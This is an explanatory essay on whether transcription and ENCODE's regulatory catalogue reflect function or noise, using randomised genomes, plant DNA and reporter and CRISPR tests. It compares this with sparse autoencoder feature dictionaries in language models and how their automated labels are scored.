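Camellato and colleagues concluded that accidental transcription is uncommon in these cells. They wrote that much of the very low-level transcription detected across the genome may be experimental artefact, while transcription well above that level "may well be functional". No earlier experiment had given defenders of widespread function as much support. But this one tested one sequence in one kind of cell, and the fly experiments suggest that cells at an early stage may be unusually strict about what they transcribe. Eddy (2024) discussed the experiment in *Mammalian cells repress random DNA that yeast transcribes*. Adey and colleagues cite that commentary for the objection that 100,000 bases are too few, because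 native transcription is itself patchy at that scale.

### A prediction for the whole genome

Adey and colleagues addressed the objection about length by using predictions instead of an experiment. They used Puffin-D, a neural network that other researchers had trained on human data. It takes 100,000 bases of sequence at a time and predicts where transcription starts. It predicted 2,258,412 start sites in the native genome, a realistic total given that an ENCODE experiment on one line of human blood cells had detected 2,218,983. They then gave the network randomised versions of the whole genome.

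| Version of the genome | Predicted start sites | Share of native | Clusters of start sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 2,258,412 | 100% | 287,993 |
| Reversed | 522,771 | 23% | 47,125 |
| Shuffled within 100 bases, neighbouring pairs kept | 444,570 | 20% | 67,639 |
| Shuffled across 100,000 bases, neighbouring pairs kept | 17,272 | 0.8% | 6,338 |
| Single bases shuffled within 100 bases | 8,498 | 0.4% | 2,332 |
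| Single bases shuffled across 100,000 bases | 101 | 0.004% | 52 |

A cluster is a group of start sites with no more than 25 bases between neighbours. The reversed genome has more start sites than the genome in the third row but fewer clusters, so even the order of the baselines depends on whether one counts start sites or clusters.

All the randomised genomes are far below the native one. The highest baseline gives an excess of 0.77. Adey and colleagues concluded that noise cannot explain most transcription in the human genome, whereas the yeast experiments suggest that it can in yeast.

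The prediction also helps explain why the reversed *HPRT1* locus was silent in mouse cells. In the reversed genome the clusters lie about 66,000 bases apart on average, so a piece the size of that locus should contain about 1.5. If clusters were scattered evenly at random, such a piece would contain none about one time in five, and more often if they bunch together. One silent piece of that length is therefore compatible with half a million accidental start sites in the whole genome.

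This all depends on whether a network trained on real human DNA can predict what a cell would do with DNA unlike its training data. Adey and colleagues checked the network against Camellato's sequences, and it correctly predicted no transcription in either reversed version. That check is useful, but it covers only silent DNA, so it can't show that the network would recognise an accidental start site that cells really use.

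They also found that the distances between clusters have three peaks, at under 100 bases, around 300 and around 15,000. The same three peaks appear in the experimental data once weak sites are left out, and on three chromosomes that were not in the network's training data. On those chromosomes, the predicted start sites were about 1,970 bases apart, compared with 1,380 in the genome as a whole. The chromosomes may have fewer start sites, or the network may do better on sequence it has seen. In the second case, the native total is somewhat inflated, and a fairer comparison would put the reversed genome at about a third of the native density.

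Transcription that starts inside repeats can't account for much of the excess, even though most repeats are transposable elements, many of which carry their own promoters. Repeats fill 40 percent of the genome but contain only 6.5 percent of the predicted start sites and 9.8 percent of the measured ones.

According to the abstract, randomising the repeats has little impact on predicted transcription, but this fits only some of the counts. Reversing the repeats reduces the number of clusters by 7 percent and the number of start sites by 34 percent. Shuffling them reduces the number of start sites by 57 percent. The whole loss is in the unchanged DNA between repeats, while the repeats themselves gain start sites. Either the surrounding repeats help cells to recognise real start sites, or the network does badly when half its input is scrambled.

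### Why the shuffle sets the baseline

The baselines in the table all come from the same genome and the same network, but they differ by a factor of more than 5,000 because each method of randomising keeps a different part of the original.

A hypothetical motif of eight specific bases, all G or C, would occur by chance about once in 320,000 positions in DNA that is 41 percent GC overall, like the *HPRT1* locus, because each base has a 0.205 probability of matching. In a patch that is 70 percent GC, that probability rises to 0.35 and the motif would occur about once in 4,400 positions. Many human promoters lie in such patches. Shuffling within 100 bases preserves a patch, but shuffling across 100,000 bases brings its GC content down to the average, making the motif about 70 times rarer than in the patch. In the table, the wider shuffle lowers the number of start sites 26-fold when pairs are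 kept and 84-fold when they are not.

The count also depends on whether the shuffle keeps neighbouring pairs of bases. Shuffling single bases restores CG pairs to the frequency expected by chance, so the result no longer resembles human DNA. Among the versions shuffled within 100 bases, keeping the pairs raises the count from 8,498 to 444,570.

The right baseline depends on the purpose of the comparison, which here is to estimate how active useless human DNA would be. Such DNA would still have human patches and human pair frequencies, whereas the figure of a hundred start sites in three billion bases describes a sequence that no animal has. The gentler methods may overestimate this activity, because a real promoter shuffled within 100 bases keeps its composition, which selection may have produced. Reversal keeps the patches but increases the number of CG pairs. Anyone who reports activity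 "above random" therefore has to say which random baseline they used. Researchers who compare trained neural networks with randomised ones face the same choice.

The type of activity matters too. Adey and colleagues took their shuffling methods from Luthra and colleagues, who had used another deep-learning model to predict chromatin and found similar patterns in random and native DNA. Adey's group suggests that any DNA in a nucleus has to take on some chromatin structure but does not have to start transcription. If so, chromatin marks, which covered more than half the genome in ENCODE's data, are weaker evidence of function than transcription start sites.

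### Plant DNA in human cells

Some of the same researchers have also made measurements in living human cells. A group in Japan had made a human cell line that carries much of the genome of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, several hundred times as much foreign DNA as in Camellato's experiment. Brett Adey and Austen Ganley used this plant DNA as a stand-in for random sequence, because plants and animals separated so long ago that it should contain few evolved signals that work in a human cell.

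Michael Le Page reported their first results in *New Scientist* in December 2025. His article, as quoted by Sandwalk, said the non-coding plant DNA had about 80 percent as many start sites per thousand bases as human non-coding DNA, which makes the excess only 0.2. Sandwalk took this as a strong sign that almost all the activity in ENCODE's data is noise, and Graur told Le Page that the study confirmed "what has been obvious for years".

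The group was more reserved two months later in a conference abstract, *The levels of background transcription and splicing in the human genome* (Ganley, Adey and colleagues, 2026). It describes human cells with about 40 percent of the plant's genome in one chromosome. The cells transcribe the plant DNA, mostly from places that do not match the plant's genes, so most of the starts are accidental. But they transcribe it more sparsely than native DNA, especially into RNA with poly-A tails. The group infers that selection is responsible for many native transcripts, and describes human transcription as "a mix of background noise and function".

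The two accounts don't contradict each other, since 80 percent is also sparser. It is harder to explain why the same researchers obtained 80 percent from plant DNA and at most 23 percent from a randomised human genome. Part of the difference comes from the denominator. The 80 percent comes from comparing non-coding DNA with non-coding DNA, while the 23 percent comes from comparing a randomised genome with a native one that still has all its genes and their promoters, where start sites are densest. Another part may come from the plant DNA, which is foreign but has evolved. Human cells cut pieces out of RNA copied from the plant DNA mostly at the plant's own introns, so plants and animals clearly share some signals, which would raise the baseline. Puffin-D may also underestimate accidental transcription in unfamiliar sequence. Adey and colleagues say that experiments with random DNA in human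 cells have to settle this, and Ganley and colleagues propose using the plant data to train better models.

Other foreign genomes may soon allow the same test. Thompson (2026), in *Human-plant hybrid created after 2 billion years of species growing apart*, reports that researchers have put DNA from a red alga into hamster and human cells, which passed it on for dozens of generations.

### What an excess can come from

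Adey and colleagues suggest several ways that selection could explain the excess, if it is real and large. Many of the transcripts could be uncharacterised functional RNAs, although most show no sequence conservation. The act of transcription could be useful even if the RNA is not, for example by pushing proteins off the DNA. Or many start sites could belong to enhancers, where transcription often begins. All of these explanations require selection strong enough to maintain the sites in a species with a small effective population, and Adey and colleagues acknowledge that it is disputed whether selection is that strong.

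Mutation bias could make even useless human DNA start transcription more often than a shuffled sequence does, without any selection. Some mutations are more frequent than others, and over millions of years this gives DNA a characteristic composition. If that composition happens to resemble the sequences where transcription starts, predicted start sites should fall steadily as shuffling removes more of it, and they do. However, the strongest known bias in human mutation is the loss of CG pairs, and Camellato's reversed DNA remained silent after the researchers had removed all of them, which is evidence against this explanation.

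A baseline that allowed for mutation bias would be a sequence evolved on a computer at human mutation rates without selection. None of the versions in the table was made this way. Even that baseline would not account for DNA that used to have a function, such as a dead gene whose promoter still works. Such DNA would also add to the excess while doing nothing for the organism.

Finally, a start site is a point, and ENCODE's transcription figures were for coverage, the share of bases inside some transcript. The two can differ a great deal. As an illustration, suppose that each cluster of start sites produces one transcript of 30,000 bases, and that the clusters are scattered at random over 3.1 billion bases. The share of the genome covered is

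1 − e^(−clusters × 30,000 ÷ 3.1 billion).

This gives coverage of 94 percent for the 287,993 clusters of the native genome and 37 percent for the 47,125 of the reversed genome. The reversed genome has a sixth as many clusters but two-fifths of the coverage, because native transcripts would overlap much more. Accidental transcripts may be shorter than 30,000 bases, in which case the coverage would be lower. Nobody has measured how much of a large random sequence human cells would transcribe, so it is unknown how much of ENCODE's transcribed coverage is noise.

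## 2014 to 2026: a narrower catalogue and tests by perturbation

After 2012 the ENCODE consortium built its main catalogue around DNA that might regulate genes. It left out RNA and the broad histone marks, the two signals that had contributed most to the 80 percent. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) describes the resulting registry of 926,535 human candidate regulatory elements, which cover 7.9 percent of the genome. The abstract gives no figure for how much of the genome is functional.

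### How a stretch of DNA becomes a candidate

The consortium started from DNase I sites, the places where chromatin is open, in hundreds of samples of cells and tissues. Sites from different samples often overlap, so software grouped them and kept one representative of each group. The consortium then scored how far the signal at each representative rose above the average for an experiment, and took the highest score from any sample. To enter the registry, a site needed a high score for openness and for at least one of these signals:

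- H3K4me3, the histone mark typical of places where transcription starts
- H3K27ac, a histone mark typical of active enhancers
- binding by CTCF, a protein that helps to fold DNA into loops and can shield genes from nearby enhancers

The label depends on the second signal and on the distance to the nearest known start of transcription. A site that has H3K27ac and lies more than 2,000 bases from any known start is labelled a candidate distal enhancer. Candidate distal enhancers make up 72.1 percent of the registry, and candidate promoters make up 3.7 percent.

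Requiring two signals is stricter than the union rule of 2012, which accepted one. But a high score in a single sample is still enough. Only 25 human samples had gone through all four assays, so the consortium also admitted sites that were open in one sample and had the second signal in another, and labelled these entries provisional.

The consortium claims much less by calling a region a "candidate" than it did by calling one a "functional element". Moore, Purcaro and Weng (2017), in *Navigating the ENCODE Encyclopedia*, describe candidates as regions that "may function as regulatory elements". Known enhancers and promoters have these signals, so a site that shares them is worth testing. Graur and Doolittle had objected to treating that resemblance as proof of function, and the registry uses it only as grounds for a hypothesis.

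No experiment could refute a claim that a particular site "may" be an enhancer, but the registry as a whole is testable because its entries should show more evidence of function than other DNA. All classes of candidate are more conserved between species than randomly chosen regions, promoters most and CTCF sites least. Of the human candidates, 56 percent have a matching sequence in the mouse, compared with 24 percent of random regions of the same size.

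### From 0.9 million candidates to 2.37 million

The registry grew to 1,063,878 human entries in 2021, according to ENCODE's version history. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements*, which appeared in January 2026, reports 2.37 million. Its abstract does not give their coverage, but if they average about 260 bases, as the 2020 entries did, the registry now covers around 20 percent of the genome. In 2012, DNase sites and regions bound by transcription factors covered 19.4 percent.

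Looser entry rules explain part of the growth. Nassar (2026), in *New ENCODE cCREs track available for human (hg38)*, lists eight classes of candidate elements. One requires only open chromatin, and another requires only a bound transcription factor at a site that is not especially open. ENCODE (2026) counts 245,985 entries in the first class and 105,286 in the second. The 2020 rule would have excluded all of these entries, which make up about 15 percent of the registry.

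The expanded registry also includes "functional characterization data". According to the abstract, two kinds of reporter assay, CRISPR perturbation and tests in mouse embryos "have profiled" more than 90 percent of the human candidates. A profiled candidate is one that has been tested, even if it showed no activity. Zhiping Weng, who led the work with Jill Moore, described the coverage as "some form of functional measurement" in UMass Chan Medical School's *UMass Chan scientists annotate largest map yet of human genome’s regulatory switches*.

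Reporter assays must account for most of the 90 percent, because CRISPR and mouse experiments usually test far fewer candidates. One of the two kinds, STARR-seq, places each fragment of DNA inside the reporter gene itself. An active fragment then increases production of RNA containing its own sequence, so a laboratory can test an enormous number of fragments at once. But *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation* (2026) states that researchers have characterized only a small fraction of the candidates in relevant cellular systems.

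The publicity still uses some of the language of 2012. Weng refers to 90 percent of human "regulatory elements", without the word "candidate". The university's article adds that much of the DNA outside genes "serves in a regulatory capacity". That is hard to defend, because the whole registry covers perhaps a fifth of the genome, even counting candidates that did nothing when tested.

### Reporter tests

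Kwasnieski and colleagues (2014), in *High-throughput functional testing of ENCODE segmentation predictions*, tested predictions that ENCODE's software had made from histone marks and other signals. They chose 2,100 sequences: 1,200 predicted enhancers and 300 predicted repressed regions from the leukaemia line K562, and 600 enhancers predicted only in embryonic stem cells. They placed up to 130 bases of each beside a reporter gene on small circles of DNA, which they put into K562 cells. Like White's group the year before, they used scrambled sequences as controls, here keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases.

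About 26 percent of the predicted K562 enhancers were active. One of the two criteria for activity required a sequence to drive the reporter more strongly than 95 percent of the scrambled controls did, so about 5 percent of inert sequences would pass it by chance. The abstract calls 26 percent "a significant fraction", while the discussion calls it "only a small fraction".

The other results were mixed. Enhancers predicted only in stem cells did no better than scrambled DNA in the leukaemia cells, as expected if the predictions capture differences between cell types. But sequences labelled "weak enhancers" were more active than those labelled "enhancers", and sequences from repressed regions did not repress expression. Transcription factor motifs also identified active sequences better than chromatin did. A statistical model based on motifs ranked an active sequence above an inactive one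 80 percent of the time, against 73 percent for a model based on chromatin signals and general sequence properties.

The consortium reported higher rates for its 2020 registry. In a published reporter experiment on a blood cell line, 44 percent of the candidates were active, compared with a background rate of 12 percent. *Massively parallel characterization of transcriptional regulatory elements* (2025) reports that 41.7 percent of more than 680,000 sequences tested in three cell types were active. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each depends on the threshold for activity and on the sequences tested.

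The consortium also tested 151 predicted enhancers in mouse embryos, a much more demanding test because the reporter has to switch on in the predicted tissue. It did so for 67 of them. The success rate was 60 to 75 percent for the candidates with the strongest signals and 20 to 27 percent for the weakest ones tested. Even those weakest candidates ranked around 3,000th in lists of roughly 100,000, so about 97 percent of each list went untested. If the success rate keeps falling further down the lists, most of the candidates would fail.

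A reporter assay can err in both directions because it tests a sequence outside its normal place in the genome. A real enhancer may show no activity if the fragment is too short, or if it needs its own promoter, its neighbouring DNA or a different kind of cell, so Kwasnieski and colleagues regarded 26 percent as a lower bound. A sequence that is inactive in closed chromatin may work on a circle of DNA, and most of the random sequences tested in flies could also drive a reporter somewhere. A sequence that drives a reporter may therefore not act as an enhancer in the genome.

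### Silencing a candidate in place

Researchers use CRISPR interference to test candidate DNA elements in their normal place in the genome. A short guide RNA leads a form of Cas9 that cannot cut DNA to a chosen site, where an attached repressor closes the chromatin. If a nearby gene then produces less RNA, the candidate was helping to raise its transcription. This comes much closer than a binding assay to testing for a causal role, although it does not show whether the effect matters to the organism.

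In *A Genome-wide Framework for Mapping Gene Regulation via Cellular Genetic Screens* (2019), Gasperini and colleagues silenced 5,920 candidate enhancers in K562 cells. They found 664 pairs in which silencing a candidate changed the expression of a gene, 470 of them with high confidence. One candidate can affect several genes, so at most 11 percent of the candidates had a detectable effect.

*An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026) combined and reanalysed earlier perturbation experiments in K562 cells. In 471 of 10,356 pairs of a candidate and a gene (4.5 percent), perturbing the candidate significantly lowered the gene's expression. This is not the share of candidates that work, because an enhancer that regulates only one gene will be negative for its other neighbours.

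The negative pairs may also include real enhancers with small effects. Gschwind and colleagues kept only negative pairs for which the experiment had a good chance of detecting a drop of more than 15 to 25 percent in the gene's output, so an enhancer responsible for a tenth of that output could count as negative. Such enhancers may be common. In *An unbiased survey of distal element-gene regulatory interactions with direct-capture targeted Perturb-seq*, Ray and colleagues (2025) silenced 1,425 candidates in two human cell lines, chosen at random to avoid the selection bias that could distort results from earlier datasets. They estimated that most of the regulatory effects were small.

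Kellis and colleagues had already warned that a backup element can hide a loss and that some effects appear only in rare cells or conditions. Silencing can miss a real enhancer for two further reasons:

- The affected gene may lie outside the search area. *CRISPRi screening in cultured human astrocytes uncovers distal enhancers controlling genes dysregulated in Alzheimer’s disease* (2025), a screen of 979 candidates in brain cells, examined genes within 500,000 bases of each one.
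- The repressor may not shut the candidate down. Vučićević and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitive dissection of a genomic regulatory landscape using bulk and targeted single-cell activation*, note that the usual tools work less well on distant elements than on those near a gene.

Cutting out the DNA avoids the last problem but creates another. An enhancer is hundreds of bases long, and *Breaking enhancers to gain insights into developmental defects* (2023) explains that the small change left by a single cut may not disable it. Researchers therefore use pairs of guides that cut on both sides of the enhancer. *Genome-wide Cas9-mediated screening of essential non-coding regulatory elements via libraries of paired single-guide RNAs* (2024) describes 254,203 such pairs, aimed at all 13,539 enhancers that ENCODE had predicted in K562 cells. For many of these enhancers, no pair could remove the whole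 region without a high risk of cutting elsewhere, so the researchers aimed at the core instead.

A null result is therefore evidence against a large effect on nearby genes in the cells tested, but only weak evidence about anything else. Explaining why a test might have missed a function does not show that the function exists, and the success rates so far do not support counting untested candidates in the catalogue as working enhancers.

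### Ninety-two million links

An enhancer is of limited use to a geneticist who does not know which gene it regulates. Gschwind and colleagues therefore built a model, ENCODE-rE2G, to predict these links. They trained it on the 10,356 tested pairs, using properties such as how open the chromatin is at the candidate and at the gene, how far apart the two are and how often they touch in the nucleus. The model gives each pair a probability of being linked. They set the cutoff to recover 70 percent of the positive pairs in the training data, so the model misses the other 30 percent.

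The model predicted 92,176,227 links across 1,458 samples from 369 cell types and tissues, an average of 63,221 per sample. This total counts a link again in every sample where the model predicts it, so the number of different pairs must be smaller. In an average sample, the linked elements cover 0.89 percent of the genome.

The predictions are based on perturbation experiments, an advance over relying on correlations between signals. But the training data came from a single leukaemia line, so links in the other cell types are mostly extrapolations. Gschwind and colleagues checked the model against perturbations in four other cell lines and against genetic variants with known effects. They reported state-of-the-art accuracy in a comparison with 616 other models.

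### What the catalogue is good for

The catalogue's main practical use is interpreting disease variants. Genome-wide association studies compare the DNA of many people and find variants that are more common in those with a given trait or disease. Most of these variants lie outside protein-coding sequence, and neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so a study usually identifies a group of variants without showing which one affects the trait or disease. The catalogue can suggest which to test first. For example, Moore and Weng's team found that variants associated with red blood cell traits lay in regulatory regions that affect *KLF1*, a gene that controls red blood cell development. Disrupting one of these regions reduced the activity of *KLF1*, though other genes may play a secondary role.

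The more of the genome the catalogue covers, the less a match means. The table shows how many of 20 variants from a study would lie inside an element if variants fell at random with respect to the catalogue.

| Catalogue | Share of the genome | Variants inside by chance, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All ENCODE elements, 2012 | 80% | 16 |
| Candidate registry, 2026 (estimated) | about 20% | 4 |
| Candidate registry, 2020 | 7.9% | 1.6 |
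| Linked elements in one average sample, 2026 | 0.89% | 0.2 |

A match in the last row is informative, provided that the researcher chose the relevant tissue beforehand. Searching all 1,458 samples for any match amounts to pooling them. In *Paired DNA and RNA sequencing uncovers common and rare variation regulating human retinal gene expression* (2026), for example, variants associated with gene expression were unusually common in the registry's promoters and in enhancers close to genes. When the researchers pooled all cell types, these variants were not unusually common in the registry's distal enhancers, which were by far its largest class in 2020. The enrichment was highest in candidates specific to the retina.

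Germain and colleagues had defended ENCODE for its value to medicine, and the later catalogues support that defence. But those catalogues are useful because they exclude most of the genome. Filtering by the 80 percent of the genome that ENCODE called functional would have left 16 of the 20 variants on the list.

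## 2023 to 2026: dictionaries of features in language models

While ENCODE was narrowing its catalogue, researchers who study how language models work internally began to build catalogues of their own. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. Many layers contain neurons, units that each compute one number per token. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher can infer little about what the model is processing from the fact that this neuron is active.

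According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The directions overlap, so this works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore suggests that researchers may be able to recover the features by looking for a set of directions from which they can rebuild any activation by adding up only a few.

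Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, but the neurons still responded to several things at once. They explain why using the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first situation, the network predicts that token with certainty and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average prediction penalty is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in the first two situations, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers this penalty, so it favors the neuron that fires in two situations. They then left the language model as it was and trained a second network on its activations.

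### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder takes the activations at one place in the model, a list of n numbers called x. It converts them into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original list from the few entries that are not. The entries of f are the latents. In the standard form:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of adjustable weights, b_enc and b_dec are lists of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

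loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose x holds two activations and the dictionary consists of the three directions above. Suppose also that the encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, and that all the constants are zero. If x is (2, 0), the measurements are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so f is (2, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (2, 0) exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

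If the first two features are both active at strength 1, x is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The right two latents become active, but only at half strength, so the decoder rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) and the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. This interference is why superposition depends on sparsity. It is much weaker in a real model, because a list of thousands of numbers has room for a huge number of almost perpendicular directions.

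The penalty also makes latents systematically too weak. In the first case, the autoencoder could lower its loss by using 1.95 instead of 2, because the error would rise by 0.0025 while the penalty would fall by 0.005. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each token. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give each latent its own threshold and penalise the number of active latents instead of their strength.

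### A second model fitted to the first

ENCODE's software decided where each element began and ended, but the DNA was already part of the genome before anyone ran an assay. A latent, by contrast, is a unit of the autoencoder, and the language model runs without it. Researchers who choose a different dictionary size or penalty get different latents from the same model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of three sizes on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Asking how many San Francisco features the model has may therefore make sense only for a particular dictionary.

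Lieberum and colleagues call the units of their dictionaries "latents" to distinguish them from the features that the model is supposed to contain. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, so readers can easily assume that every dictionary unit is part of the model. Bricken and colleagues, who use the word for both, took an "agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description added afterwards.

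Bricken and colleagues found evidence that features exist beyond a single model. One of their latents responds to Arabic script. When they trained a second language model from a different random start and fitted a dictionary to it, they found a latent whose activity correlated with the first one's at 0.91. But both models had learned from the same text, so the match could partly reflect the text. They acknowledged that dictionary learning mixes properties of the data with properties of the model.

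There is also no equivalent of the genome's three billion bases, so nobody can calculate what share of a model's features a dictionary covers. Researchers instead measure how well the dictionary rebuilds the activations, and the result depends on the comparison they use. Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the rebuilt ones. Measured against replacing the activations with zeros, their dictionary preserved 98.2 percent of the model's performance. But zeros damage the model so badly that even a poor dictionary scores well on this measure. Gao and colleagues preferred a comparison based on training computation. With the rebuilt activations, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

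### How a latent gets its label

A dictionary gives each latent only a number, and millions of latents are too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers therefore use language models to write the descriptions. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large collection of text and, for each latent, collect the passages that activate it most strongly.
2. Mark the activating tokens in those passages, show them to a second language model, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
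3. Mix new passages that activate the latent with others that may not. Give a judge, usually another language model, only the description, and ask it to predict which passages activate the latent.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real activations.

The meaning of a score depends on how the test is designed. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each description on 14 passages: two that activate the latent most strongly, two sampled in proportion to their activation and ten chosen at random. Because most latents are inactive on nearly all text, a judge that always answers "inactive" will get about ten of the 14 right, or 71 percent, if the score is simply the share of correct answers. Bricken and colleagues instead measured the correlation between predicted and real activations over 540 tokens per latent, so their scores are not comparable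 with these.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the pipeline with five cheaper ways to score descriptions. Two have become common. Detection tests predictions about whole passages, and fuzzing tests predictions about particular tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Predictions of activity based on the descriptions were right 85 percent of the time but missed 36 percent of the real activations. The study calls most of its descriptions "faithful" because they can be used to tell which text activates a latent.

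A description can also score well when it is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores high because it covers every activation, and the test contains few passages where "stop" appears but the unit does not activate. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and units become rarer and more specific.

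Rare latents raise the same problem as rare functional DNA. Suppose a latent is active in one passage out of 1,000, and its description correctly flags 95 percent of those passages but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. The description scores 95 percent on a test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages, but on ordinary text fewer than 2 percent of the passages it flags activate the latent.

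Another weakness is that the strongest examples, used in the first step, may not be typical. Bricken and colleagues checked their Arabic latent across its whole range. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the latent was active. The share was only 25 percent when the latent was barely active and 98 percent when it was strongly active. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes on Templeton's paper, objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" because most of the time that latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had reported that its weaker activations include other bridges and tourist attractions, but they argue that strong activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most. This reasonably defends the name as shorthand, but not as a description of everything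 that activates the latent. Researchers still rely on strong examples. *Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026) describes inspecting the inputs that activate a feature most as the way to check what it responds to.

Better sampling would fix much of this, but the score would still measure only how well a description predicts when a latent is active. The judge is given no information about what the language model does afterwards, so a description could predict activity perfectly even if every later layer ignored that direction. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that, because the autoencoder is trained only on activations, its latents could in theory reflect structure in the text "without any relevance to the network's function". A good label is like a reliable ENCODE map of where a protein binds, which doesn't show that the binding regulates anything.

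Bricken and colleagues therefore added a separate score for the output side. They used the model's weights to calculate which next tokens each latent makes more likely, then asked a language model to pick those tokens from a list in which half were random, using only the latent's description. It was right 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The calculation suits their model because it has only one layer, so a latent's effect on the output is nearly proportional to its activation. In a deeper model, many later layers can change that effect. Paulo and colleagues developed an intervention score, which evaluates descriptions of what changes when someone alters a latent, and found that they could use it to explain latents that the activation-based methods missed. Most published labels have not been tested in this way.

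Even as measures of activation, the scores need a random baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionaries with partly random components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states a similar result for whole language models.

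### What the builders claimed

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues published a very small-scale demonstration, using a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and concentrating on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. They set aside 168 latents that were never active in 100 million examples and 292 that were almost never active. One of the researchers rated a sample of 162 latents and neurons, without knowing which were which, for how well a single explanation fitted the behaviour of each. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis.

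"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) concluded that the typical latent is interpretable, and that several latents studied closely, chosen because they were easy to analyse, are causal units that match no single neuron. The paper's main dictionary recovered 79 percent of what the layer of neurons contributes to prediction, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5 percent. The paper advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because of doubts that all the latents were cleanly interpretable.

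Templeton and colleagues showed in May 2024 that the method works on a commercial model. The largest of their three dictionaries had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. In all three, the rebuilt activations explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the real ones. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million. Some latents responded to abstract subjects, such as errors in computer code, and others to deception or dangerous weapons. The researchers warned against reading much into the existence of latents for deception or weapons, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

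*Scaling Monosemanticity* also reported that its dictionaries were incomplete. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them. They thought a dictionary of all the model's features would probably need to be orders of magnitude larger. They also had no ground truth to optimise for, so training minimised reconstruction error and latent activity as stand-ins for interpretability.

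A month later, Gao and colleagues described a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. Only 7 percent of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million live ones, more than in the earlier dictionary that was twice as large. They acknowledged that a large fraction of the activations they sampled did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

Lieberum and colleagues then made the method available to outsiders by releasing dictionaries for every layer of two open models from Google and for selected layers of a third. The release included more than 400 autoencoders with more than 30 million latents in total, and producing it took over 20 percent as much computation as training GPT-3. They noted that many of the latents probably overlap, called sparse autoencoders "an immature technique", and said there was no consensus on how to measure a dictionary's quality.

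### The current dictionaries

Since then, developers have mostly extended dictionaries to more models and more layers. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), released in May 2026, provides dictionaries for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. The dictionaries' widths add up to about 37 million latents, but this counts most dictionaries twice because the team trained them at two sparsity levels. Counting each once, as in *Gemma Scope*, gives about 26 million.

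| Publication | Language model | Where in the model | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | a one-layer test model | its only layer of neurons | 4,096 in the main dictionary, 131,072 in the largest |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | the middle layer | about 34 million in the largest dictionary, 12 million of them live |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | one layer, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million, about 15 million of them live |
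| Lieberum and colleagues | three sizes of Gemma 2 | every layer of two models, a few layers of the third | over 30 million in all |
| *Qwen-Scope* | seven Qwen models | every layer | about 26 million in all, or 37 million with both sparsity versions |

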